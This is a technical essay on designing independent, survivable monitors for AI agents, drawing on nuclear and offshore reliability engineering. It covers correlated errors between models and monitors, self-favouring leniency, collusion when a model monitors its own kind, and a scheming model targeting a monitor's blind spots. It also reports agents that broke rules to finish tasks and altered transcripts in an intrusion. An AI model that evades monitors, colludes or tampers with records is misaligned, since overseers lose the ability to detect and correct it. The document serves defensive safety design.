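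Suppose the login detector is now as good as the monitor. Each misses 41% of the tenth of sessions that are hardest for it and 1% of the rest, so each misses 5% overall. The joint miss rate then depends on how much the two hardest tenths overlap.

| Share of the monitor's hard sessions that are also hard for the detector | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 1.7% |
| Half | 0.89% |
| One in ten | 0.25% |
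| None | 0.09% |

A company that multiplies 5% by 5% is therefore assuming that only about one in ten of the monitor's hard sessions is also hard for the detector. Such a small overlap is possible if the detector looks at logins and never reads the agent's reasoning. It is less likely if both are language models that read the same transcript, and experiments on correlated errors provide some evidence of how much less likely.

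A good second barrier need not be very accurate. Suppose it misses 30% of sessions but is equally likely to miss an easy one and a hard one, so its misses have zero covariance with the monitor's. The monitor misses 5% of sessions, so together they miss 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. This is slightly better than adding a second monitor that misses only 5% but is more likely to miss the same hard sessions, so a company that chose by accuracy alone would pick the worse barrier.

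Offshore companies can get negative covariance between valve failures by staggering the valves' tests. If a crew tests the shutdown valves once a year, the chance that a valve is stuck rises from zero just after the test to 2% just before the next one. Leaving shared causes aside, two valves tested on the same day are both stuck 0.013% of the time on average, because their chances of being stuck peak together. If the crew tests them six months apart, the figure falls to 0.008%, below the 0.01% found by multiplying their average chances of being stuck.

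Software has no such calendar, and it is much harder to know in advance which cases will be difficult for a method. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They advise choosing different methods anyway and then measuring what the pair achieves.

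### A complex barrier and a simple one

A joint failure rate is difficult to measure when it has to be very low. Littlewood and Rushby offer a way around this for one kind of paired system. In the early 1990s, Littlewood had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contained no mistakes. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

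The argument treats the two systems as different kinds of thing:

1. The complex channel fails on some share of demands, pA, which testing can estimate.
2. The simple channel is either perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters however long it runs, or it is not. Assessors give a probability, pB, that it is not.
3. Either channel can make the plant safe alone, so the system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
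4. If the simple channel is imperfect, the assessors assume that it fails every time the complex one does.
5. Perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Someone who learned that the simple channel had a flaw would have no new reason to expect the complex channel to fail on the next demand.

The last premise allows the assessors to multiply, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The covariance disappears because a hidden flaw is present on both easy and hard demands, much as the barrier in the earlier example missed 30% of every kind of session. The drawback is premise 4, under which an imperfect simple channel gets no credit even if it works nearly all the time.

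The assessors' beliefs can still be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may start to suspect that both design teams misunderstood what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + pA × pB

In their example, pA is one in 1,000, pB is one in 100 and C is one in 100,000, so the total is about two in 100,000, half of it from C. They note that British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability of common-cause failure no lower than one in 100,000, so improving the channels would soon do little to reduce the total.

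The assessors must also be sure of the inputs. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Suppose a company is 95% confident that its monitor misses at most 5% of serious sessions, and 90% confident that the chance of a flaw in its simple barrier is at most 1%. It can then be at least 85% confident that the product of these two probabilities is at most 0.05%.

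That 0.05% works out to one missed session in about eight years, but the company should not expect misses at that steady rate. Either the simple barrier is perfect and nothing gets past it, or it has a flaw and up to 12 sessions a year may get through. The 1% is how likely the company thinks the flaw is, whereas the monitor's 5% is a frequency the company can measure.

### Which AI safeguards are simple enough

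According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a highly assured guard around an AI component should not use AI to perceive the world or to decide what to do. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when it leaves, and ordinary guidance can bring it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard would need to recognise pedestrians and road signs, which usually takes machine learning.

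| AI safeguard | Could it be perfect? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule that blocks connections from the agents' machines to live customer systems | Possibly | The rule is short, and engineers can state exactly what it must do |
| Software that holds a command until a verdict arrives | Possibly | It only has to recognise whether there is a verdict |
| Complete sandbox | Doubtful | It relies on a large amount of operating-system and network software |
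| Activation probe | No | The arithmetic is simple, but the probe learned from examples and makes errors |
| Language-model monitor | No | It already misses some sessions |
| Human reviewer | No | People make mistakes |

For a language-model monitor in the role of the simple channel, pB is 1, so it gets no credit under Littlewood and Rushby's formula. The monitor may still have value, but the company must justify that value by measuring joint misses. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. A monitor that misses one session in 20 fails far too often to qualify.

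Even if the holding software worked perfectly, it would release a command that the monitor had wrongly cleared, so it is not a second channel. The remaining candidate is the permission rule, which can stop a session that the monitor has misjudged.

A rule can also be wrong even when it is carried out correctly. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 incident in which the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitoring system treated the aircraft's very fast roll as faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the cockpit displays for a while. The monitor had met its specification, but the roll was real. In the running example, a rule that admits anyone with a valid password would work as designed and let the agent in with a stolen one. A rule that checks which machine is connecting would stop it.

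The claim of perfection must cover everything the rule depends on, including the software that enforces it and the staff who can grant exceptions. If testers find that the finished rule fails to block even one connection, then under Littlewood and Rushby's argument the company must abandon the claim and replace the barrier, rather than just fix the fault and keep the same figure.

The largest limitation is that a simple rule covers only some of the events. An agent that has permission to work on a live system may still delete the wrong data, and a rule about connections cannot tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one. Suppose the rule applies to 80% of serious sessions, with a 1% chance that it has a flaw, and the monitor misses 5% of each kind. The joint miss rate is then

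20% × 5% + 80% × 5% × 1% = 1.04%

This is about 2.5 sessions a year instead of 12, but the rule covers almost none of them. Extending the rule to more sessions would therefore help much more than making it more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task so that a simple guard can cover more of it, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. The AI company could similarly do more of its work on copies of customer data and close the live systems to most agents. If the rule then covered 95% of serious sessions, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.3%.

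This would also block some harmless work, as simple barriers often do. Nuclear plants deal with the same problem with a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown. It keeps the plant within safe limits without shutting it down, so emergency shutdown is rarely needed. An AI monitor could do the same for the permission rule by pausing agents that are heading towards a blocked system, and it could be useful without being perfect.

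### Independence requirements for the running example

The requirements below cover the monitor, the login detector and the permission rule. The detector needs its own records, because using the shared logging service would violate the first requirement.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Shared dependencies | The company lists every service, data source, account and team on which more than one of the barriers relies; no single failure on the list disables two of them |
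| Authority | Each barrier can stop a session without the agreement of another |
| Joint misses | For each kind of event that involves a login, at most 4 of 300 staged cases get past both the monitor and the detector |
| Claimed miss rate | The company bases its claim for the monitor and the detector on joint test results, not on the product of their separate miss rates |
| Permission rule | The agents' machines can connect only to live systems on an approved list; a single failure to block ends the claim that the rule may be perfect |

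The testers would have to stage the 300 cases on a copy of the live systems, so that both barriers face the same events. If the monitor misses 5% of cases and the detector independently misses 10%, there is only about a 2% chance of five or more joint misses. If the true joint rate is 2.2%, as in the logging example, the chance of five or more is about 80%. The test is therefore a good way to detect dependence between two barriers.

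The test is much better at showing that failures are not independent than at showing that they are. If a pair passes with four joint misses, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about 3%, not 0.5%. To claim 0.5%, it would need about 600 cases without a single joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent in critical systems generally, but they consider it feasible to gain modest confidence in independence and to find signs that it is absent.

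## How far an AI monitor shares the failures of the model it watches

A monitor can miss a much larger share of failures by the agent it watches than of failures in test cases from elsewhere, because whatever misled the agent may also mislead the monitor. For example, an agent might use a password it finds in a settings file because people often do so in the public code it learned from. A monitor that learned from the same code could find nothing unusual in this.

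In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) treats independence as a property of a pair of systems. The same monitor may be independent of one agent and share most of its blind spots with another. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can have in common, from training data to the standard a check applies. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. Its list is a useful start, but for monitoring it also needs to include the accounts and machines that both systems use.

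### Seven things an agent and its monitor may share

| Shared cause | How it could make the monitor miss a session | Separation that removes it | Separation that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or ancestry | One model is a copy or descendant of the other, so both misjudge the same situation | A monitor from an unrelated line of models | A new prompt, or a smaller version of the same model |
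| Training data | Both learned from code in which people reuse any password they find | A check that did not learn from text, such as a permission rule | A model from another company that used much the same text |
| Alignment method | Human raters rewarded plausible explanations, so one model offers them and the other accepts them | A monitor trained on verified cases of misbehaviour | A different base model trained on the same kind of ratings |
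| Input channel | Both read a label that wrongly calls a live system a test copy | A record that comes from the live system itself | A second model that reads the same transcript |
| Infrastructure and credentials | An account that the agent can use also controls the monitor's settings or records | Separate machines, accounts and administrators | A different model on the same machines and accounts |
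| Developers | One team overlooks the same kind of event in the agent's training and the monitor's instructions | A second team that writes its own list of events | A different model set up by the same team |
| Written specification | The access policy does not say whether an agent may use a password it finds | A review of the policy by the owners of the customer systems | Any number of models or teams that follow the same policy |

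Buying the monitor from another company therefore only partly separates its failures from those of the model it watches. The purchase changes the weights and probably some of the alignment training, but Ghanem notes that different developers typically train on much of the same data. It also leaves the buyer's logs, accounts and access policy unchanged.

The login detector on the customer systems avoids most of these causes because it doesn't learn from text and it reads its own records. But if the access policy wrongly allows a login, the company will probably configure the detector to allow it too.

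Shared infrastructure is a special case, because an outage that stops both the agent and the monitor does no harm. The danger comes from a fault that stops only the monitor, or from an account that gives the agent some control over the monitor.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Ghanem argues that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view start to share its errors. In the running example, the reviewer could read the held session and record a judgement before seeing the monitor's explanation.

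### Programs written by separate people

The classic evidence that separate development is not enough to make failures independent comes from human programmers. In multi-version programming, separately written versions of a program vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

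Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and sometimes eight failed on the same input. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

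Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they could find no evidence that their critics had tested for independence in the study said to contradict theirs. A NASA-led project that used a process close to the one the critics recommended had also found that failures among its 20 programs were not independent.

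The reply also reports that many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. A company therefore can't conclude that two monitors' misses are independent just because it finds different explanations for them.

Voting still helped. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases and the average group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 0.00015% of cases, nearly 500 times less often than a single program.

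### The same specification given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200-case entry test. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 such joint failures, where fewer than three were expected.

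Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Using a different agent tool did little to prevent shared failures. When two faulty programs came from the same tool, they failed on exactly the same cases in 34 of 52 pairs (65%), compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different tools.

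A smaller group of failures supports the last row of the table. The specification was unclear about how to measure an angle. The two possible readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers under the program's rounding rule. Adding more programmers or models would not have fixed this, because they would all have worked from the same ambiguous specification.

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence in favour of voting, since the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The single-program average is somewhat misleading because one program failed 10,469 times, while the others averaged about 173 failures. About two thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures. This suggests that voting either removed the geometry mistake completely or left all of it in place. A second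 monitor is likely to help just as unevenly, catching errors that only one model makes but not those that both make.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That figure fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, which is a good reason to prefer an unrelated model to a second prompt for the same one.

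These percentages don't transfer directly to monitoring, because a vote requires a majority of versions to be correct, while one monitor is enough to flag a session. Writing a program is also a different task from judging a transcript. The closest evidence on judgement comes from studies of how models answer questions and grade each other's answers.

### Errors that grow more alike with capability

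*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

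On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On Stanford's, sharing a company added only 2 points, and each model's accuracy mattered more. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, so a company could have bought both expecting independent opinions and received nearly identical ones on those questions.

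Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the effect of capability more closely. Accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. The researchers' measure of similarity therefore subtracts this chance agreement. It also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

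Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which is weak evidence that similar alignment training contributes. They did not establish the cause, and the models they tested are much less capable than those companies now use as monitors. If the trend has continued, the best monitor for catching difficult cases may also be the one that shares most of the agent's errors.

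*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But this measure probably overstates the models' shared blind spots. If two good forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points, even though neither made a mistake.

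Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on the same questions in multiple-choice form and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

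Kim and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer that it lacks the knowledge to recognize. For a monitor, the first error would be a missed session and the second a false alarm. A weak monitor watching a much stronger agent could therefore raise many false alarms about steps that are correct but too difficult for it to assess.

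### Models that judge their own actions

A monitor is most closely related to the model it watches when both are the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes and uses of email. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. In one version, the model rated the action in a new conversation, as if a user had sent it. In the others, the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model produced and rated it in a single response.

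Models were more lenient when judging actions that appeared to be their own. In a test with code, the chance that a model rated a random working solution above a random faulty one fell from 99% when it rated the code in a new conversation to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe change when it appeared to be their own. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this leniency. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if it read the code in a new conversation.

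A company can easily remove the leniency a model shows when it reviews its own work in the same conversation by giving the monitor the transcript in a new one, though asking the agent a follow-up question is cheaper. But the monitor still has the blind spots that come from sharing the agent's weights.

The experiment also shows that the usual way of testing monitors, on a fixed collection of other models' mistakes, can overstate how well they work. The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just produced, and in the code test it vanished when the code came from another model. A company that tests its monitor the usual way could therefore measure 99% and get 89% in use. It should test the monitor on the current agent's own actions, in the format used in daily operation.

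### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

A monitor is needed only when the agent's own training has failed to make it safe, so it matters whether the monitor's training has the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique may not provide safety.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another model's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. According to Dung and Mai, these share five of the seven failure modes:

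- a very large or sudden increase in capability
- a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned
- narrow training that causes misbehaviour in many other areas
- tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations

Other combinations overlap less. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. In representation engineering, developers find and change the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that these two techniques clearly share only one weakness, the last one on the list, which affects six of the seven techniques.

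Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. It identifies which failures could affect a technique but not how likely they are, so two techniques that share five failure modes might still rarely fail together. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, which Dung and Mai regard as a promising addition because it differs so much from the techniques they compare.

That describes a permission rule fairly well, but it is less true of a language-model monitor, which has also been through alignment training. If the agent learned from human ratings to give convincing excuses, the monitor may have learned from similar ratings to find them convincing. The difference between training and monitoring would then give less protection than it appears to.

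### Should the strongest model watch its own kind?

OpenAI's March 2026 monitor raises this question because it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. One objection was that a model that had started to scheme could decide not to report itself. Monitoring is meant to avoid having to trust the agent, but this arrangement seems to require trusting a model of the same kind.

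Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, accepted the concern and said the company needs to watch for and measure collusion. But Williams thought OpenAI should rely mainly on the strongest models for now. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came from agents too intent on completing a task, or on seeming to complete it. Several monitors, including older models, also read every session.

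For misbehaviour of this kind, the reply is persuasive. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its work has no obvious reason to expect help from the monitor, and a strong monitor is better at following a long technical session. Excessive eagerness might make the monitor more thorough, since its task is to find violations. It could also make the monitor less thorough, if both models treat a forbidden shortcut as a sensible way to finish the job.

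The reply is weaker on scheming. OpenAI had not found any in real use, but a monitor that concealed scheming by similar models would produce the same result, so the absence of alerts can't settle the dispute. The older monitors provide better evidence because they may not have the same reason to conceal it. Williams did not give the most useful figure, which would be the number of real cases that the older monitors caught after the strongest monitor had missed them.

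### A trusted monitor may not be independent

A company can have either trust or independence without the other. Trust is about what a model is likely to do on purpose, while independence is about which sessions the monitor misses, for whatever reason.

An older version of the agent's own model may be trusted because it is too limited to deceive anyone, but it is not independent if it has the same ancestry, training data and blind spots. A powerful model from a competitor may make quite different mistakes, but the agent's developer may know too little about its training to trust it. A small model is not necessarily safe either, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

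Khullar and colleagues point out that the leniency they found resembles collusion, although the models they tested are very unlikely to have been scheming. A monitor can therefore excuse its own model's actions without scheming, so ruling out bad intentions does not rule out this kind of failure.

A trusted model usually has lower recall because it is less capable. Suppose the strong monitor in the running example catches 95% of serious sessions and an older, trusted model catches 80%. With 240 serious sessions a year, the strong monitor misses 12 and the trusted one misses 48. Suppose also that the trusted model catches half of the sessions the strong one misses. It would catch 80% of them if the two models' misses were independent, but both models probably have trouble with some of the same kinds of sessions.

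| Monitor | Missed per year if the strong model reports what it finds | Missed per year if it never reports its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 12 | 240 |
| Trusted model only | 48 | 48 |
| Both, and either can raise an alarm | 6 | 48 |

If the company can run only one monitor, the strong model has fewer misses on average as long as the chance that it stays silent is below about 16%. But the average is a poor guide, because missing all 240 sessions could be far more than 20 times as bad as missing 12. Running both is at least as good as either alone in each column, which supports OpenAI's use of several monitors, but it produces more false alarms. If each monitor flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and they flag different ones, the reviewers get about 2,000 false alarms a month instead of 1,000.

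### Testing the monitor where another layer has failed

Ghanem suggests a ratio that a company can measure. It is the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher one means the monitor shares some of the agent's blind spots.

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the cases that testers wrote but 15% of those in which the company's agent took a forbidden action unprompted, a ratio of 3. In real use, the agent produces every serious session, so the monitor would miss 36 a year rather than the 12 that the testers' cases suggest. Its recall would be 85%, below the required 95%.

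The company can do the same for any other layer by collecting cases that layer has missed and measuring how many the monitor also misses. This measures dependence more directly than the earlier test, in which the monitor and the login detector both faced 300 staged cases. If the detector misses 10% of cases, only about 30 of those 300 show how the monitor performs when the detector has failed.

| Layer that has already failed | Cases | Requirement for the monitor |
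|---|---|---|
| The agent's training | 100 sessions in which the current agent took a serious unauthorised action without an instruction to do so | Misses at most 8 |
| The login detector | 100 staged sessions that the detector missed | Misses at most 8 |
| A second AI monitor, if the company counts it as a separate layer | 100 staged sessions that the second monitor missed | Misses at most 8 |

If a monitor passes one of these tests, the company can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such cases is no higher than 15%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% will pass about 94% of the time. If the true rate is 34%, as for the two similar monitors in the earlier example with hard cases, it will almost never pass.

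The tests require a lot of preparation. Testers need to stage about 1,000 sessions to find 100 that the login detector misses, and about 2,000 to find 100 that a second monitor with 95% recall misses. The recall test's rules on separate cases and on retesting after a change of model also apply.

Two language models may well fail the last test. The company could still run both, since the second would catch some of what the first misses, but it should count them as one layer when it decides whether it has enough barriers.

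## Survivability: working during the event and against an adversary

Survivability is a barrier's ability to keep working during the event it is meant to handle. An emergency shutdown valve, for example, usually has to close while something nearby is on fire. A monitor can meet every requirement during normal operation and still stop working once a serious incident begins.

### A valve in a jet fire

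After the Piper Alpha disaster, British law required emergency shutdown valves on all North Sea oil and gas risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed. Operators also had to protect the valves from fire, explosion and impact as far as reasonably practicable. *Performance of Passive Fire Protection in Jet Fires* (Shirvill, 1992) describes how Shell decided what this protection had to achieve.

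The worst fire Shell considered was a jet fire, in which gas from a high-pressure leak burns like a blowtorch against the valve. The actuator, which closes the valve, was needed only for the first 15 minutes, so Shell required it to stay below 100°C for that long. The valve itself had to stay below 300°C for two hours, based on how long the fire or the evacuation might last.

In 1990, Shell tested eleven products from five manufacturers in real jet fires. All the protection systems already had a fire rating from furnace tests, which control the temperature but not the speed of the gas. Only one valve enclosure met Shell's two-hour requirement. Two soft jackets, one with a four-hour rating, failed within minutes because the jet penetrated them and ripped them apart. One manufacturer strengthened its jacket and removed some of the joints, and the new version passed a test of actuator protection.

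The jackets had a survivability problem, whereas a valve that has already rusted open when the fire starts has an integrity problem. HSE's *Investigations into the immediate and underlying causes of failures* mentions about 180 failures of riser shutdown valves, both in tests and in real demands, and identifies the valves' age as a main theme.

Survivability is worth separating from the other half of PSA's robustness, the ability to cope with unforeseen conditions, because the two need different evidence. A company can test a valve against a fire it has described, but it can only leave a margin for conditions that nobody has thought of.

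### Design loads

To require that a system survive an accident, engineers have to specify how severe the accident is. Havtil's *The facilities regulations* (2010) define a dimensioning accidental load as one that a function or system must withstand for a given period. The load might be the heat of a fire or the pressure of an explosion. Engineers must design the equipment for a load at least as large, called the design load.

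Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance* sets the minimum requirement for equipment that supports a platform's main safety functions, such as keeping the structure standing and at least one escape route open until everyone has left. These functions must survive any accidental load with a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 or more. Over a platform's 30-year life, a load exactly at that limit has about a 0.3% chance of occurring.

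To avoid choosing a load that is too mild, engineers also may not reduce it by assuming that fire water will cool the equipment, and they must combine functional and environmental loads in the most unfavourable way. For load-bearing structures, Havtil's *§ 56 Load-bearing structures and maritime systems* also requires an organisationally independent party to verify the analyses.

An AI developer can't estimate its 1-in-10,000-year incident because nobody has the records to do so. It can instead describe a severe but credible incident and design for that. Bloomfield and Rushby call such incidents design-basis events and give the largest credible tsunami as an example. They warn that it may be difficult to list enough of these events for AI.

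The rule about fire water applies directly. The developer should set the monitor's load on the assumption that the sandbox and the permission rule have not made the incident any smaller. In the running example, the design load could be the following combination:

- 300 sessions start taking unauthorised actions within one hour.
- Total traffic is twice the normal level.
- The agents have administrator rights on the machines they run on.
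- The shared logging service is down or contains false entries.

The company also has to say how long each part must last. The monitor, like the actuator, has to work only until responders have stopped the agents. The records are like the valve and have to outlast the incident, because investigators will need them for months.

### Reviewers, records and accounts during an incident

Reviewers would be overwhelmed first. They normally get about 1.4 alarms an hour, but with 95% recall the monitor would flag 285 of the 300 sessions within one hour. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 71 hours, so about 70 people would have to work at once to keep up.

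A cheaper solution is to make one decision for a whole group of alarms. If ten arrive within the same clock hour, the software could pause all the agents and call an incident lead. If false alarms were independent, ten would fall in the same clock hour only about once in 50 years at the usual rate. In practice, one change to the agents' tools could cause a dozen in an afternoon, so the rule would trigger more often than that. The incident lead also needs a deputy, which PSA gives as an example of robustness in an organisation.

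The monitor also needs reliable records. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered parts of some transcripts. The software that carries out an agent's commands should therefore write the record and immediately send a copy to storage where the agents' accounts cannot change or delete anything.

Accounts need the same separation, because the monitor may not survive an incident if an agent can obtain an account that controls it. One of the main safety functions in Havtil's regulations is keeping the rooms where crews fight an accident usable until everyone has left the platform. For an AI developer, the counterpart is a small set of machines, accounts and communication channels that responders can still use when they no longer trust the ordinary ones.

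Responders should also avoid depending on the affected agents. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the company investigated the break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-source model from a different developer. A company that uses its own agents to search its logs should have such a model ready and check beforehand that it doesn't refuse to read attack transcripts.

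### Safe states when the monitor is lost

In the running example, the software pauses agents when the monitor is down. Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* similarly requires a platform's shutdown system to enter or maintain safe conditions if a fault prevents it from functioning. Staff in the control centre must also be able to make the facility safe by hand, without relying on the programmable parts of the system.

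The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, has a related standard for the process industry. Its first edition, IEC (2003), requires companies to define the safe state for each safety function. They must also identify states that are safe separately but dangerous when they occur together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare. Once the system reaches a safe state, it normally stays there until someone resets it.

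To pause an AI agent safely, the software stops its processes, closes its connections and suspends its passwords. But an agent paused halfway through moving customer records could leave them split between two databases, so the company should have agents do such work in reversible steps. If every agent restarts at once after an outage, the backlog could overload the monitor and stop them all again, so staff should restart them in batches.

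The mechanism that produces the safe state can also fail. HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* describes a spring-return valve that stuck open after the rods holding its spring in place failed, apparently because of corrosion. An AI developer should therefore switch off the monitor, perhaps once a month, and check that the agents pause. The pausing software should be simple and contain no AI. IEC's 2003 text rules out AI for some programmable controllers.

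### The cost of stopping work

With 99.9% uptime, the monitor is down for about 43 minutes a month. The earlier estimate of 1,000 delayed sessions includes only those that would start during that time. Each outage also interrupts every running session, or about 1,400 if sessions last an hour on average. Ten four-minute outages would therefore interrupt about 14,000 sessions, ten times as many as one 43-minute outage, even though uptime is the same. IEC requires companies to set a maximum rate for spurious trips, which are shutdowns without a real cause. An AI developer needs a similar limit, or staff will soon want to switch off the pause.

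The benefit of pausing is small by comparison if outages are unrelated to what the agents are doing. If 20 serious sessions a month occur at random times, only about one every four years would coincide with an outage. But OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident mentions an outage that agents caused in its internal infrastructure in early July. If an agent's behaviour can bring down the monitor, serious sessions will be much more common during outages than at other times. That possibility is the main reason to pause despite the drawbacks.

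The company could, however, relax the earlier requirement to pause all sessions. When a part without a backup fails, IEC allows the plant to keep running during a limited repair period if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much. Similarly, agents that can reach only an isolated test copy could continue for up to an hour, with the permission rule blocking all other connections and the monitor reading the records later. If nine in ten sessions qualified, this would prevent 90% of the interruptions.

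When a risk is predictable, a company can stop work beforehand. *Unmanning procedures* (Lian, 2026) sets out conditions for shutting down an offshore facility and removing its crew before a storm. The structure must still pass a strength check, which can use a combination of waves, wind and current with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. An AI developer could likewise pause its riskiest sessions before maintenance on the monitor, but this won't help with most agent incidents, which come without warning.

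### Survivability requirements for the running example

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monitor under load | During the design load, the monitor still returns verdicts on live-system commands within 10 seconds, until responders have stopped the agents |
| Records | The software that runs commands copies each one within 5 seconds to separate storage; no agent account can change the copy, and the company keeps it for a year |
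| Credentials | No account that an agent has or could obtain from its machines can change the monitor, the records or the stop control |
| Loss of the monitor | Sessions that can reach a live system or the internet pause within 2 minutes; isolated sessions may continue for up to 1 hour; staff restart paused sessions in batches |
| Spurious pauses | At most 12 general pauses a year without a real cause |
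| Review capacity | Ten alarms within an hour pause all agents; an incident lead or deputy takes charge within 15 minutes |
| Response | Staff can stop every agent by hand without using the monitor or the agents' own platform; a tested model from another developer is ready to help investigate |

The company can check most of these in a drill on a copy of its systems. The drill has to reproduce the conditions of the incident, as with the fire jackets, because a monitor that handles twice the normal traffic on a quiet day may still fail under those conditions.

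### A fire does not study the barrier

All the failure rates in the template face a common objection, which is that a fire doesn't study the barrier but a capable model might. The argument goes as follows:

1. A failure rate measured in tests predicts later failures only if the later demands resemble the tests.
2. Fires, leaks and corrosion do not adapt to the barrier, so tests can continue to resemble them.
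3. A capable model that is acting against its instructions may choose its actions according to what it expects the monitor to miss.
4. Its actions will then be concentrated where the monitor is weakest, and may shift when the company improves the monitor.
5. For such a model, the probability of failure on demand therefore has no fixed value that the company could measure beforehand.

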